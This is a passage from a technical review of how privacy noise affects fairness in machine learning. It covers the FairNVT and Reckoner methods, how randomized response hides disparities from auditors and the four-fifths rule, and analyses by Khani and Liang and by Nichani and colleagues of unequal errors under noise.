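The privacy mechanism limits the total information in $Z$ to epsilon. Training then maximises the last term, the information about a person's features beyond what their group already reveals, while keeping a minimum amount of information about the task. The more of the total that term takes up, the less is left for information about the group. With two groups, though, a person's group carries at most 0.69 in these units, so an epsilon of 1 does not by itself prevent $Z$ from revealing everyone's group. The 46-point limit above does prevent it, because it means that with two groups of equal size, nobody could guess the group correctly more than about 73% of the time. How much the information formula adds to that limit depends on how well the encoder performs.

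### FairNVT and noise aimed at group information

Adding the same kind of noise to every feature blurs useful information along with proxies. Targeted noise is meant to blur only the part of the data that reveals the group. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to image classifiers in *FairNVT*. They start from a vision transformer, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They keep the original network frozen and train two sets of small add-on layers, called adapters, along with the layers that make the predictions. The trained layers amount to about 6% of the network's size.

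One set of adapters produces a task embedding, trained to predict the label, such as whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The other set produces a sensitive embedding, trained to predict the protected attribute, such as gender. An orthogonality loss penalizes overlap between the two embeddings, which pushes them to carry different information.

The program then shrinks the sensitive embedding if it exceeds a fixed size, a step called clipping, and adds Gaussian noise to it. Clipping stops the network from producing ever larger numbers to overcome the noise. The final classifier receives the clean task embedding and the noisy sensitive embedding side by side. FairNVT adds fresh noise during training and whenever the finished model makes a prediction.

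Training can also include a fairness loss, which penalises the model for any difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This targets the demographic parity gap directly. Computing the loss requires the true attribute of everyone in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need that attribute.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of face images, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and UTKFace. They computed all gaps with true attributes and averaged over three runs. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training of the same type of network, then the result for FairNVT. Gaps are in percentage points.

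| Task and protected attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender (CelebA) | 89.6%, 93.1% | 16.9, 9.9 | 8.4, 0.8 | 98.7%, 51.6% |
| Big nose, age (CelebA) | 80.2%, 82.1% | 25.0, 10.9 | 19.2, 2.3 | 88.3%, 67.6% |
| Wavy hair, gender (CelebA) | 84.4%, 84.7% | 31.1, 18.9 | 31.3, 5.6 | 98.6%, 62.8% |
| Gender, age (UTKFace) | 97.3%, 97.7% | 19.5, 18.4 | 1.3, 0.6 | 82.7%, 50.2% |

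The CelebA results are strong because the gaps shrank a lot and accuracy rose slightly. On UTKFace, the demographic parity gap barely changed. A model that is 97.7% accurate has to reproduce most of the real difference in gender balance between the age groups, so the gap could not shrink much.

FairNVT did not always outperform other methods. When the task was to detect smiling and the protected attribute was age, another method, FairNet, left a demographic parity gap of 1.7 points, compared with 5.8 for FairNVT. When the task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies, FairNVT reduced the gender gap from 2.0 points to 1.6, and accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.6%.

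The results for big noses may also be fragile. In an experiment on batch size, the number of images the network processes at once during training, the gap was 22.9 points in a run with batches of 256 and 12.3 points in a run with batches of 128. Tang and colleagues suspect that smaller batches appeared to narrow the gap partly because they lowered accuracy, since predictions closer to random guessing differ less between groups.

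### How much the noise contributed to FairNVT's results

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, a procedure called ablation. These are their results for smiling and gender:

| Version | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.6% | 16.9 | 8.4 | 98.7% |
| Two branches only | 92.7% | 13.8 | 4.8 | 98.4% |
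| With orthogonality loss and noise | 93.2% | 14.6 | 4.9 | 52.8% |
| With orthogonality loss and fairness loss | 92.9% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 98.5% |
| Full FairNVT | 93.1% | 9.9 | 0.8 | 51.6% |

The demographic parity gap fell by seven points. About three came from splitting the network into two branches, and nearly four more from the two added losses. Adding noise to that version reduced the gap by another 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Without the fairness loss, the version with noise had a slightly larger gap than the version with two branches alone. In a separate set of single runs, noise alone raised the gap from 14.1 points to 14.8, while the fairness loss alone lowered it to 8.6, slightly below the full system's 9.1.

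The amount of noise made little difference either. The gap was 9.4, 9.9 and 9.2 points at noise levels of 1, 5 and 100. If the noise were responsible for the improvement, a hundredfold increase should have visibly changed the gap.

The total variation bound helps to explain this. The classifier uses both embeddings, and adding noise to the sensitive one can't remove group information from the task one. Even if pure noise replaced the sensitive embedding, the distance between the groups would still equal their distance in the task embedding. Tang and colleagues prove that replacing the sensitive embedding with noise makes the whole representation independent of the group, but their proof assumes that the task embedding is already independent.

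The noise nearly replaces the sensitive embedding. With the clipping limit of 10 and noise level of 5 used in the ablations, the noise has a standard deviation of 50, at least five times the largest value that clipping allows. Dropping the sensitive embedding before the final classifier is therefore an obvious comparison, but the ablations don't include it. As with randomising the group column, it is unclear what noise adds beyond deletion.

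Noise did cut the attacker's accuracy from about 98% to 52%. But the attacker must have missed some of the group information that remained. Anyone with the same embeddings could run the final classifier and guess a person's gender from whether it predicts a smile. With a demographic parity gap of 9.9 points, that guess is right 55% of the time when both genders count equally. On the same measure, the attackers scored about 51%, even with ten hidden layers. One possible reason is that half of their input was very loud noise, which may have made them hard to train. An attacker's failure therefore isn't good evidence that a classifier's decisions will be similar across groups.

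There is some evidence that noise reduces the gaps in error rates between groups. In the three-run averages, adding noise to a system that already had both losses reduced the equal opportunity gap from 2.4 points to 0.8 and the equalized odds gap from 3.0 to 1.5. In the single runs, the equalized odds gap also fell, from 3.7 to 2.5, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The benefit for equalized odds looks real but small, and it appeared only when noise was combined with the fairness loss.

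### Noise that the model learns for itself

An earlier method, Reckoner, tried to do without the protected attribute altogether. Ni, Han and colleagues presented it in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (FAccT 2024). They had noticed that a simple model's confident predictions were often its most unequal ones. On COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants, error rates for black and white defendants differed by at most 13 points when the model's confidence was below 60%, but by around 35 points when it was above 80%.

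Reckoner therefore trains one classifier on the cases where a simple model is confident and another on the cases where it isn't. It repeatedly mixes some of the second classifier's internal weights into the first, which makes the final predictions. In the main training stage it also adds "learnable noise" to the features. A small neural network generates this noise, which lies between −1 and 1 for each feature:

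$$\tilde{x} = x + \tanh(g(\eta))$$

where $g$ is the small network and $\eta$ its input. Training adjusts $g$ so that the classifier keeps the features it needs to predict the label and relies less on the others.

This noise is aimed at features that don't help with prediction, which may not be the ones that reveal the group. If a postcode predicts both race and the recorded label, nothing in training favours adding noise to it. Ni and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that when the labels are biased, learnable noise without the second classifier can reinforce the bias.

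They also ran Reckoner without the noise. In each cell, the version without noise comes first and the full version second:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Mean equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 64.95%, 64.92% | 21.2, 20.7 | 17.9, 17.5 |
| New Adult | 85.36%, 85.35% | 10.0, 9.8 | 5.8, 5.8 |
| CelebA | 79.86%, 79.47% | 14.2, 13.9 | 12.0, 11.6 |

The demographic parity gap fell on all three datasets, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The change was well within the variation between runs on COMPAS and CelebA, and about the same size as that variation on New Adult, a newer version of the census dataset. A version with noise but without the second classifier had a smaller gap on New Adult than the full system, at 9.1 points. That version also left out the initial split by confidence, and there is no matching version without noise, so the improvement can't be attributed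 to the noise.

### The price of untargeted noise

The clearest sign that noise itself can reduce a gap comes from a much cruder experiment by Tang and colleagues. They added noise to the frozen network's entire original embedding, without separate branches. The versions with and without noise both used the fairness loss, so the noise was the main difference between them. With noise, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 10.5 points to 7.0. The bound gives reason to expect this drop, since the noise now covered the classifier's entire input.

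But accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.4%. The equal opportunity gap hardly changed, and the equalized odds gap widened from 2.3 points to 4.1. These figures come from a single run on one task.

The fairness loss narrowed the demographic parity gap more than noise did and lowered accuracy less. When Tang and colleagues gave it about three times its usual weight in the full FairNVT system, the gap fell to 5.7 points and accuracy was 92.1%, one point below the standard version, although the equalized odds gap rose to 6.1 points. An organisation that can use the true attribute in training, as the fairness loss requires, would therefore have little reason to rely on untargeted noise to bring acceptance rates together. An organisation without that information could still use noise, but would need some other way to check whether the gap had narrowed.

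## The case that noise on the protected attribute hides unfairness

An auditor who has only randomized group labels compares mixtures of the real groups, so the measured gap shrinks even if the bank accepts and refuses the same people as before.

### The attenuation factor

Lamy and colleagues show that the size of this reduction depends on two numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people on record as group 1 who really belong to group 2, and $\beta$ the share of people on record as group 2 who really belong to group 1. If the bank accepts a fraction $r_1$ of group 1 and $r_2$ of group 2, the acceptance rates of the recorded groups are

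$$r'_1 = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + \alpha\,r_2, \qquad r'_2 = \beta\,r_1 + (1-\beta)\,r_2$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$r'_1 - r'_2 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(r_1-r_2)$$

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the attenuation factor, $1-\alpha-\beta$. This factor is 1 when every record is correct and 0 when the two recorded groups are identical mixtures of the true groups.

This derivation assumes that people whose group is recorded wrongly have the same acceptance rate as the rest of their true group. Randomized response ensures this, apart from chance, as long as the classifier does not use the noisy column, because the errors are then unrelated to the decisions.

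The bank accepts 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, with 1,000 applicants in each. At epsilon = 1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 26.9%, which gives the factor of 0.46. The acceptance rates are then 54.6% for recorded group 1 and 45.4% for recorded group 2, so the measured gap is 9.2 points instead of 20.

A limit on the measured gap therefore allows a larger true gap. If a regulator tolerates a measured gap of 10 points, the true gap in this example could be as large as 21.6 points.

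The equal opportunity gap shrinks in the same way, except that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are shares of the qualified people in each recorded group.

### Small groups

The factor also depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose that only 200 of the 2,000 applicants belong to group 2. At epsilon = 1, about 146 of them are still recorded as group 2, but so are 484 of the 1,800 members of group 1. More than three-quarters of the people recorded as group 2 therefore belong to group 1. The factor falls to 0.19, and the 20-point gap appears as 3.9 points.

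If $\pi$ is the true share of group 2, $q$ its share on record and $p$ the probability of keeping the true value, the general formula is

$$1-\alpha-\beta = (2p-1)\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}$$

The table shows what an auditor would measure if the true acceptance rates were 60% and 40%. The ratio is the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one, and its true value is 0.67.

| Epsilon | Measured gap, equal groups | Ratio, equal groups | Measured gap, 10% in group 2 | Ratio, 10% in group 2 |
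|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 0.91 | 1.8 points | 0.97 |
| 1 | 9.2 points | 0.83 | 3.9 points | 0.93 |
| 2 | 15.2 points | 0.74 | 8.7 points | 0.85 |
| 4.5 | 19.6 points | 0.67 | 18.2 points | 0.70 |

Noise hides more of the equal opportunity gap when the smaller group has a low base rate. If 60% of group 1 and 40% of the smaller group 2 would repay, only 7% of the qualified applicants belong to group 2. A 20-point equal opportunity gap would then appear as 2.8 points at epsilon = 1.

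A gap this small is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 applicants, the measured demographic parity gap of 3.9 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4.7 points, so the auditor could not rule out equal acceptance rates. With the true column, the auditor would find a gap of 20 points with a margin of about 7, which is clear evidence of a difference.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Lamy and colleagues consider patients who have a medical condition but leave it off a form, an error that goes only one way. Suppose 100 of the 200 members of group 2 hide their group. Everyone still recorded as group 2 belongs to it, and the measured gap is 18.9 points. If randomized response also produced 100 wrong records, about 90 of them would be members of group 1 recorded as group 2, and the measured gap would be 13.5 points.

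Two models can still be compared on the same applicants despite the noise, because the factor doesn't depend on the classifier. If the bank replaces its model and the measured gap halves, the true gap has halved too, apart from sampling error and provided neither model uses the noisy column. Comparisons between organisations are less reliable because the factor depends on the groups' shares of applicants. Two banks with the same epsilon and the same true gap of 20 points would report gaps of 9.2 and 3.9 points if group 2 made up half of one bank's applicants and a tenth of the other's.

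### Errors that are related to the decision

The formula does not cover every kind of bad group data. Many auditors guess people's groups from proxies, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that this can understate discrimination. Using proxies can also overstate discrimination. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 live in northern postcodes, and an auditor assumes that everyone in the north belongs to group 1 and everyone in the south to group 2. If the groups are equal in size, 30% of the guesses for each group are wrong, and the formula would give a factor of 0.4.

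But suppose the bank accepts 70% of northern applicants and 30% of southern ones, whatever their group. It then accepts 58% of group 1 and 42% of group 2, a true gap of 16 points. The auditor compares north with south and measures a gap of 40 points. The formula fails because the members of group 2 that the auditor puts in group 1 are all northerners, and the bank is more likely to accept northerners.

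Errors in the protected attribute reliably hide unfairness under randomized response, where the errors are unrelated to the decision by design. When groups are guessed, whether errors hide unfairness depends on how the guesses relate to the decision.

### The four-fifths rule

Some tests of unfairness use the ratio of acceptance rates instead of the difference. The best known is the US four-fifths rule for employment decisions, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Raghavan and Kim, in an article on the rule's limitations, observe that many computer scientists use it to measure whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law.

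Suppose the bank is choosing staff instead of borrowers, with the same rates of 60% and 40%. The true ratio is 0.67, which fails the test. If the groups are equal in size, randomized response at epsilon = 1 raises the measured ratio to 0.83, which passes, and the ratio would pass at any epsilon below 1.25. If the disadvantaged group makes up 10% of applicants, the ratio passes at any epsilon below about 2.6, where 7% of the records list the wrong group.

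The rule's legal future is uncertain. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses to enforce Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December.

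The ratio would still matter after rescission, because Title VII itself allows private plaintiffs and state agencies to challenge neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring for such effects. An employer that monitors with noisy data on the protected attribute could miss a disparity that a court would later see in accurate data.

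### Exact equality and near equality

If the attenuation factor isn't zero, the measured gap can be zero only when the true gap is zero. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for any number of groups, provided the classifier does not use the noisy attribute. Their theorem covers demographic parity, equalized odds, equal accuracy, equal false discovery rates (the share of accepted people who are unqualified) and equal false omission rates (the share of refused people who are qualified).

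The proof extends the two-group calculation. Each recorded group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of the true groups' rates, with weights that add up to 1, so if the true rates are all equal, the recorded rates are equal too. To prove the converse, Mozannar and colleagues show that the matrix of weights is invertible, which means that only one set of true rates can produce a given set of recorded rates. If the recorded rates are all equal, true rates equal to that same value would produce them, so those must be the true rates.

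In theory, this guarantee would let an organisation train a classifier to have no gap between recorded groups and know that the true gap was also zero, without ever looking at anyone's true group.

But the theorem concerns a whole population, and a sample will almost never show a gap of exactly zero. Mozannar and colleagues add that exact equality is computationally hard to achieve, so training methods usually aim for a gap below some tolerance, and a tolerance on the noisy column understates the true gap. At epsilon = 1, a method that brings the measured gap down to 2 points may leave a true gap of 4.3 points if the groups are equal in size, or 10.4 points if one group makes up 10% of the population. (If the organisation knows the noise level, it can tighten the tolerance to compensate.)

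### When the classifier uses the noisy column

The guarantee no longer holds once decisions depend on the noisy record. Suppose the bank decides to close its measured gap of 9.2 points by accepting a random 16.9% of the refused applicants recorded as group 2. For every 1,000 people recorded as group 2, this adds about 92 loans and raises the acceptance rate to 54.6%, the same as for recorded group 1.

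| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded group 1 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Recorded group 2 | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| Measured gap | 9.2 points | 0 |
| True group 1 | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| True group 2 | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| True gap | 20 points | 14.4 points |

About 74 of the 92 loans go to actual members of group 2 and 18 to members of group 1. The repair helps group 2, but more than two-thirds of the original gap remains, and an audit using the same column would not detect it.

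A member of group 2 now has a 50% chance of a loan if the record is correct, but only a 40% chance if it is wrong. The assumption behind the attenuation formula no longer holds, because the errors in the record affect the decisions. If the applicants went through randomized response again and the auditor used the new answers, the measured gap would be 6.7 points. That check would reduce the applicants' privacy somewhat, since two noisy answers reveal more than one.

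The same repair achieves much less when the group is small. If group 2 makes up 10% of the applicants, the measured gap is 3.9 points, and the bank can remove it with about 24 extra loans. Around 17 of those go to members of group 1, because most people recorded as group 2 actually belong to group 1. The true gap falls only from 20 points to 17.1.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that a method that simply uses the noisy attribute in its final decisions can't guarantee any level of fairness between the true groups. They single out methods that adjust a finished classifier group by group, as this repair does. But the exact-equality theorem still applies if the bank uses the noisy column only to train the classifier, not to make decisions.

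### When a correction makes the true disparity worse

The repair above at least reduced the true gap. Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, found that a correction can also make unfairness worse. They studied how to select a fixed number of candidates, as when a recruiter draws up a shortlist, rather than a classifier that judges each person separately.

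In one simulation, a program selected 100 of 500 candidates, of whom 40% on average belonged to a minority. Both groups had the same distribution of ability, and the aim was to select equal numbers from each. The program had only a probability of group membership for each candidate, so it assigned each one to the likelier group. About 40% of the candidates it labelled as minority were from the majority, while about 10% of those it labelled as majority were from the minority.

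Mehrotra and Celis scored each selection as 1 minus the difference between the groups' shares of the places, so 1 is the fairest score. With no fairness constraint, the score was about 0.81, which corresponds to roughly 40 of the 100 places going to minority candidates. The score fell as they tightened the constraint on the labelled groups, dropping below 0.7 at the strictest setting. These scores are averages over 500 trials, and two different methods showed the same decline.

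The error rates explain the result. At the strictest setting, the program picks 50 people with each label. About 30 of the 50 labelled as minority are minority candidates, as are about 5 of the other 50, for a total of 35 instead of 40. The errors also raised the share of the pool labelled as minority to more than 60%, so a quota of 50 reduced the number of people chosen with that label. A rule that set only a minimum of 50 would have done no harm here, because the unconstrained selection already met it.

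This noise was much more uneven than randomized response. Mehrotra and Celis chose it to resemble a commercial gender classifier that made far more mistakes about dark-skinned women than about light-skinned men. In a second simulation, they flipped every candidate's recorded race with the same probability, and the constraints still helped. Without noise, all the methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98. At a probability of one half, where the recorded race contained no information, the two methods that had backfired scored between 0.82 and 0.87, compared with 0.74 for a selection with no constraint. The remaining benefit must have come from the candidates' other attributes, which the program also used to estimate race.

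Even symmetrical noise can make a quota reduce minority hiring if the quota comes from outside the noisy data. Suppose an employer hires 100 people from a pool in which 10% belong to a minority and both groups are equally able. Hiring on ability alone would select about 10 minority members. After randomized response at epsilon = 1, 31.5% of the pool is recorded as minority. If the employer takes the 10% figure from a census and hires exactly 10 people recorded as minority, only about 6 of the 100 hires will actually be minority members.

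### Privacy protection or a way to pass an audit

Noise on the protected attribute has the same effect on the measured gap whether an organisation adds it to protect people or to get past an auditor. Lamy, Mozannar, Mehrotra and their colleagues treat the understated gap as a side effect of privacy protection, concealment or missing data. Their work shows that noise could get an unfair classifier through an audit, but it isn't evidence that any organisation has done this deliberately.

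An organisation that wanted to hide unfairness this way could easily claim that it added the noise to protect privacy. An epsilon of 1 gives meaningful privacy, and in the hiring example it also turns a failed four-fifths test into a pass, so nobody could infer the organisation's motive from the epsilon alone.

The organisation's willingness to disclose the noise level is more informative. Randomized response protects people even when everyone knows the probability of a wrong record, so keeping that probability secret adds nothing to the formal guarantee. Lamy and colleagues suggest publishing it along with the data, which would let an auditor allow for the shrinkage. A bank that withholds the noise level makes this adjustment much harder, whatever its reasons.

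Even mild noise added in good faith can hide part of the disparity for a small group. LinkedIn's audits use six categories and an epsilon of 4.5, which changes only about 5% of the records. But if a group made up 5% of the population, about 17% of the people recorded as members would belong to other groups. Without a correction, a comparison between that group and everyone else would understate the gap by about 18%.

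Often the data doesn't record group membership at all. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs. In 2019, married couples who shared their finances reported on Twitter that the two spouses had received very different credit limits. To check its model for discrimination, Apple would have had to guess customers' gender from proxies. Regulators face the same problem. According to Mehrotra and Celis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated borrowers' race from surnames and locations when assessing lenders.

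Demographic data may become scarcer in US employment. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual workforce reports it has required from larger employers since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, while civil rights groups said the agency would lose a way to find discrimination. An auditor can see when data is missing, but one who doesn't know that the protected attribute was recorded with noise has no reason to doubt the disparity calculated from it.

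## The case that noise makes errors more unequal

Noise makes predictions less accurate, and one group can lose more accuracy than another even when everyone's data receives the same amount of noise. If a bank adds noise to its applicants' features, the groups' acceptance rates may move closer together, as the argument for feature noise implies, while the bank's error rate rises more for one group than for another.

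### Why equal noise produces unequal errors

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that errors can differ between groups even without a shortage of information about one group, such as too little training data. Researchers often blame unequal errors on such a shortage. In the paper's model, training data is unlimited, the labels are correct, and features relate to outcomes in the same way in both groups.

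They study regression, which predicts a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the bank wants to predict the amount $y$ an applicant could repay, which depends only on the applicant's financial strength $z$, so that $y = \beta z + \alpha$. The bank sees only a noisy version of $z$, $x = z + u$, where the noise $u$ averages zero and is unrelated to everything else.

The usual way to fit a line, least squares, sets the slope to the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. The noise leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variance, so the fitted slope is

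$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \beta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

Noise in applicants' recorded scores makes the bank's fitted line flatter than the true slope. The line still passes through the overall average, so it pulls every prediction towards that average. This is reasonable because an applicant with an unusually high recorded score has probably been helped by the noise. But the bank underestimates people who are truly above average and overestimates people who are truly below it, and one group may contain more of the people it underestimates.

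In Khani and Liang's example, $y$ equals $z$. One group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the other has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. Their results fit a population in which the lower group is twice as large as the higher one, although their text states the reverse. The overall mean is then 2. The variance of $z$ is 8/3, of which 2/3 comes from differences within the groups and 2 from the difference between their means. This gives

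$$\text{slope} = \frac{8/3}{8/3+1} = \frac{8}{11}, \qquad \text{intercept} = \left(1-\frac{8}{11}\right) \times 2 = \frac{6}{11}$$

The average prediction for the higher group is 3.45, which is 0.55 too low. For the lower group it is 1.27, which is 0.27 too high. The predicted gap between the groups is 2.18, although the true gap is 3. The same formulas show what happens at other noise levels:

| Noise variance | Slope | Predicted gap | Higher group underestimated by | Lower group overestimated by |
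|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last row also describes a bank that leaves the feature out, which Khani and Liang treat as noise with infinite variance. Everyone then gets the same prediction, so the predicted gap is zero, but the average errors are largest.

Whether an overestimate helps or harms someone depends on what the model predicts. A member of the lower group may welcome a larger loan, though they may later struggle to repay it. If the model predicts crime, overestimates make the lower-risk group look more dangerous than it is.

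The errors also differ in size. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.64 in the lower group and 0.90 in the higher one. Khani and Liang prove that this difference depends on the amount of noise and on how much the groups differ in mean, variance and size. The smaller group often has larger errors because the line pulls every prediction towards the overall average, which is closer to the larger group's average.

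The bank could equalise these errors if it knew the true line and applied it to the noisy scores. Predictions would then be right on average in both groups, and the mean squared error would be 1 in each. But the flattened line gives lower errors, 0.64 in one group and 0.90 in the other, so switching to the true line would make predictions less accurate for both groups.

Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem, because the slope depends on variances, not on the number of records. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same features repeatedly, which lets an organisation estimate the noise and correct for it.

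### What happens when the model knows the group

A model that also receives the group column can fit a separate intercept for each group. In the example, the slope then depends only on the variance within groups and falls to (2/3)/(2/3 + 1) = 0.4. The intercepts are 0.6 for the lower group and 2.4 for the higher one. The average error is zero in both groups, and the mean squared errors drop to 0.34 and 0.52.

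But the model also treats people with the same financial strength differently depending on their group. If two applicants both have a true $z$ of 2.5, the model predicts, on average, 1.6 for the one from the lower group and 3.4 for the one from the higher group. Without noise, it would have predicted 2.5 for both and ignored the group column, which adds no information once $z$ is known. Noise in the other features therefore makes a model rely more on the group column, while noise in the group column itself has the opposite effect.

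This reliance can also outlast the differences that produced it. Suppose the two groups come to have the same average financial strength. A model without the group column immediately has the same average error in both, while a model with the column keeps adding 1.8 to the predictions for one group until the bank retrains it. Khani and Liang calculate that retraining on one old batch of data and $K$ new ones leaves roughly $1/(K+1)$ of the original discrepancy.

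They tested the theory on three real datasets, adding equal amounts of normally distributed noise to every feature except the group column and averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for a model without the group column as noise increased. It also gives the difference between the groups' average outcomes, in standard deviations.

| Prediction and groups | Records | Difference in average outcome | Gap in squared error | Gap in average error |
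|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of US communities, race | 1,994 | 1.10 | Grew | Grew |
| Law students' final grades, race | 20,798 | 0.87 | Grew | Grew |
| Law students' final grades, sex | 20,798 | 0.005 | No increase | No increase |
| School students' final grades, sex | 649 | 0.26 | No increase | Grew |

The pattern of results fits the theory even though these datasets break several of its assumptions, since the true relationships aren't linear and the features may be less informative for one group. Noise didn't visibly make errors more unequal between male and female law students, who had almost the same average grades. White students made up 86% of the law dataset, and noise increased errors more for the minority. Supplying the group column prevented that increase, as the theory predicts.

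### How noise affects the best possible classifier

In Khani and Liang's example, noise makes regression errors more unequal between groups, but noise can also bring error rates closer together. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study when each happens for classifiers. They examine how easily a classifier could separate qualified from unqualified people within each group, and how much this changes with noise.

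Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the features among a group's unqualified and qualified members. The Chernoff information between them is

$$C(P_0,P_1) = -\min_{0<s<1} \log \int P_0(x)^{1-s} P_1(x)^{s}\,dx$$

The Chernoff information, $C$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The best possible classifier has an error rate of at most $e^{-C}$. Nichani and colleagues compute $C$ for each group and call the absolute difference between the two values the Chernoff difference. They assume that each group has its own classifier and that half of each group is qualified.

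For normal distributions there is a simple formula. If the averages of a group's qualified and unqualified members are a distance $d$ apart, both have variance $v$, and the noise has variance $\eta^2$, then

$$C = \frac{d^2}{8(v+\eta^2)}$$

The same amount of noise therefore does more damage to a group whose scores were tightly clustered. Let group 1 be the group with the larger distance $d$. Nichani and colleagues prove that the effect of noise takes one of three forms, depending on how the variances compare with the distances:

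| | Condition | Effect of increasing noise on the Chernoff difference |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $(d_2/d_1)^2 < v_2/v_1 < d_2/d_1$ | Rises to a maximum, then slowly falls |
| Case 2 | $v_2/v_1 < (d_2/d_1)^2$ | Falls to zero, rises slightly, then slowly falls |
| Case 3 | Neither of the above | Never rises |

In case 1, group 2 is harder to classify from the start and also more sensitive to noise. In case 2, group 2 is easier to classify, but only because its scores vary so little, and noise removes that advantage.

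The paper gives a numerical example of each case, with a single feature. The lowest achievable error rate in these examples is $\Phi(-d/(2\sqrt{v+\eta^2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table shows the change as the noise variance goes from 0 to 1.

| | Chernoff difference | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 2 | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
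| Case 1 | 1.26 to 3.88 | 0.03% to 0.08% | 0.1% to 7.4% | 0.1 to 7.3 points |
| Case 2 | 11.1 to 0.30 | 18.0% to 19.2% | 0.0% to 12.2% | 18.0 to 7.0 points |
| Case 3 | 4.89 to 2.10 | 0.06% to 1.8% | 20.2% to 33.4% | 20.2 to 31.6 points |

In the case 1 example, the noise raises group 1's variance from 5.9 to 6.9, which has little effect, but it raises group 2's from 0.3 to 1.3, so almost all the new mistakes are on members of group 2.

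In the case 2 example, the gap narrows through levelling down, almost entirely because group 2 becomes harder to classify. Its Chernoff information drops from 11.52 to 0.68, while group 1's drops from 0.42 to 0.38. Because the examples are symmetrical, the error rate is also the share of qualified people whom the classifier turns down. The equal opportunity gap therefore falls from 18 percentage points to 7. About 12% of group 2's qualified members lose the favourable decision, and group 1's true positive rate also falls, from 82.0% to 80.8%.

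The case 3 example shows a weakness in the Chernoff difference. Nichani and colleagues classify the example among the cases where privacy can help fairness, and the Chernoff difference falls by more than half, but the gap in error rates grows from 20 points to 32. The two measures can disagree because the Chernoff difference roughly compares the groups' error rates as a ratio, on a logarithmic scale. Group 2's error rate was more than 300 times group 1's before the noise and about 18 times afterwards. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures ratios, whereas the usual ones capture differences. But few people would call the result an improvement in fairness, because for 1,000 qualified people in each group, the noise adds 132 wrong refusals in group 2 and about 17 in group 1.

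### Is the fairness free?

Nichani and colleagues call the benefit in case 2 "fairness for free", based on curves that plot the gap in true positive rates against overall accuracy. They drew each curve by varying how readily the classifier accepted members of the harder group, while leaving the other group's classifier unchanged. In case 2, the curves for noisy data cross the curve for clean data, so at some levels of accuracy the noisy data gives a smaller gap.

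In their example, noise allows a only slightly smaller gap in true positive rates than changing a threshold does. With a noise variance of 1, both groups can have a true positive rate of 87.8% at an overall accuracy of 83.8%. With clean data and the same accuracy, changing only the harder group's threshold leaves a gap of about 1.5 percentage points.

Even this advantage disappears if the bank may change both thresholds. With clean data, it could deliberately refuse 12.2% of the qualified people in group 2 and accept more people from group 1, again giving both groups a true positive rate of 87.8%. Its overall accuracy would be 87.6%, almost four points higher than with noise. Refusing people whom the bank knows to be qualified would be hard to defend, but the noise leads to just as many refusals of qualified people in group 2, and to more loans for unqualified people. In general, an organisation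 with clean data can always add the noise itself, so it can achieve any combination of accuracy and fairness that is possible with noisy data.

The phrase is more reasonable for an organisation that must add noise to protect privacy. The gap may then narrow without further correction. But accuracy in the example still drops from 91.0% to 84.3% if the bank uses the most accurate classifier for each group, and the applicants bear the consequences.

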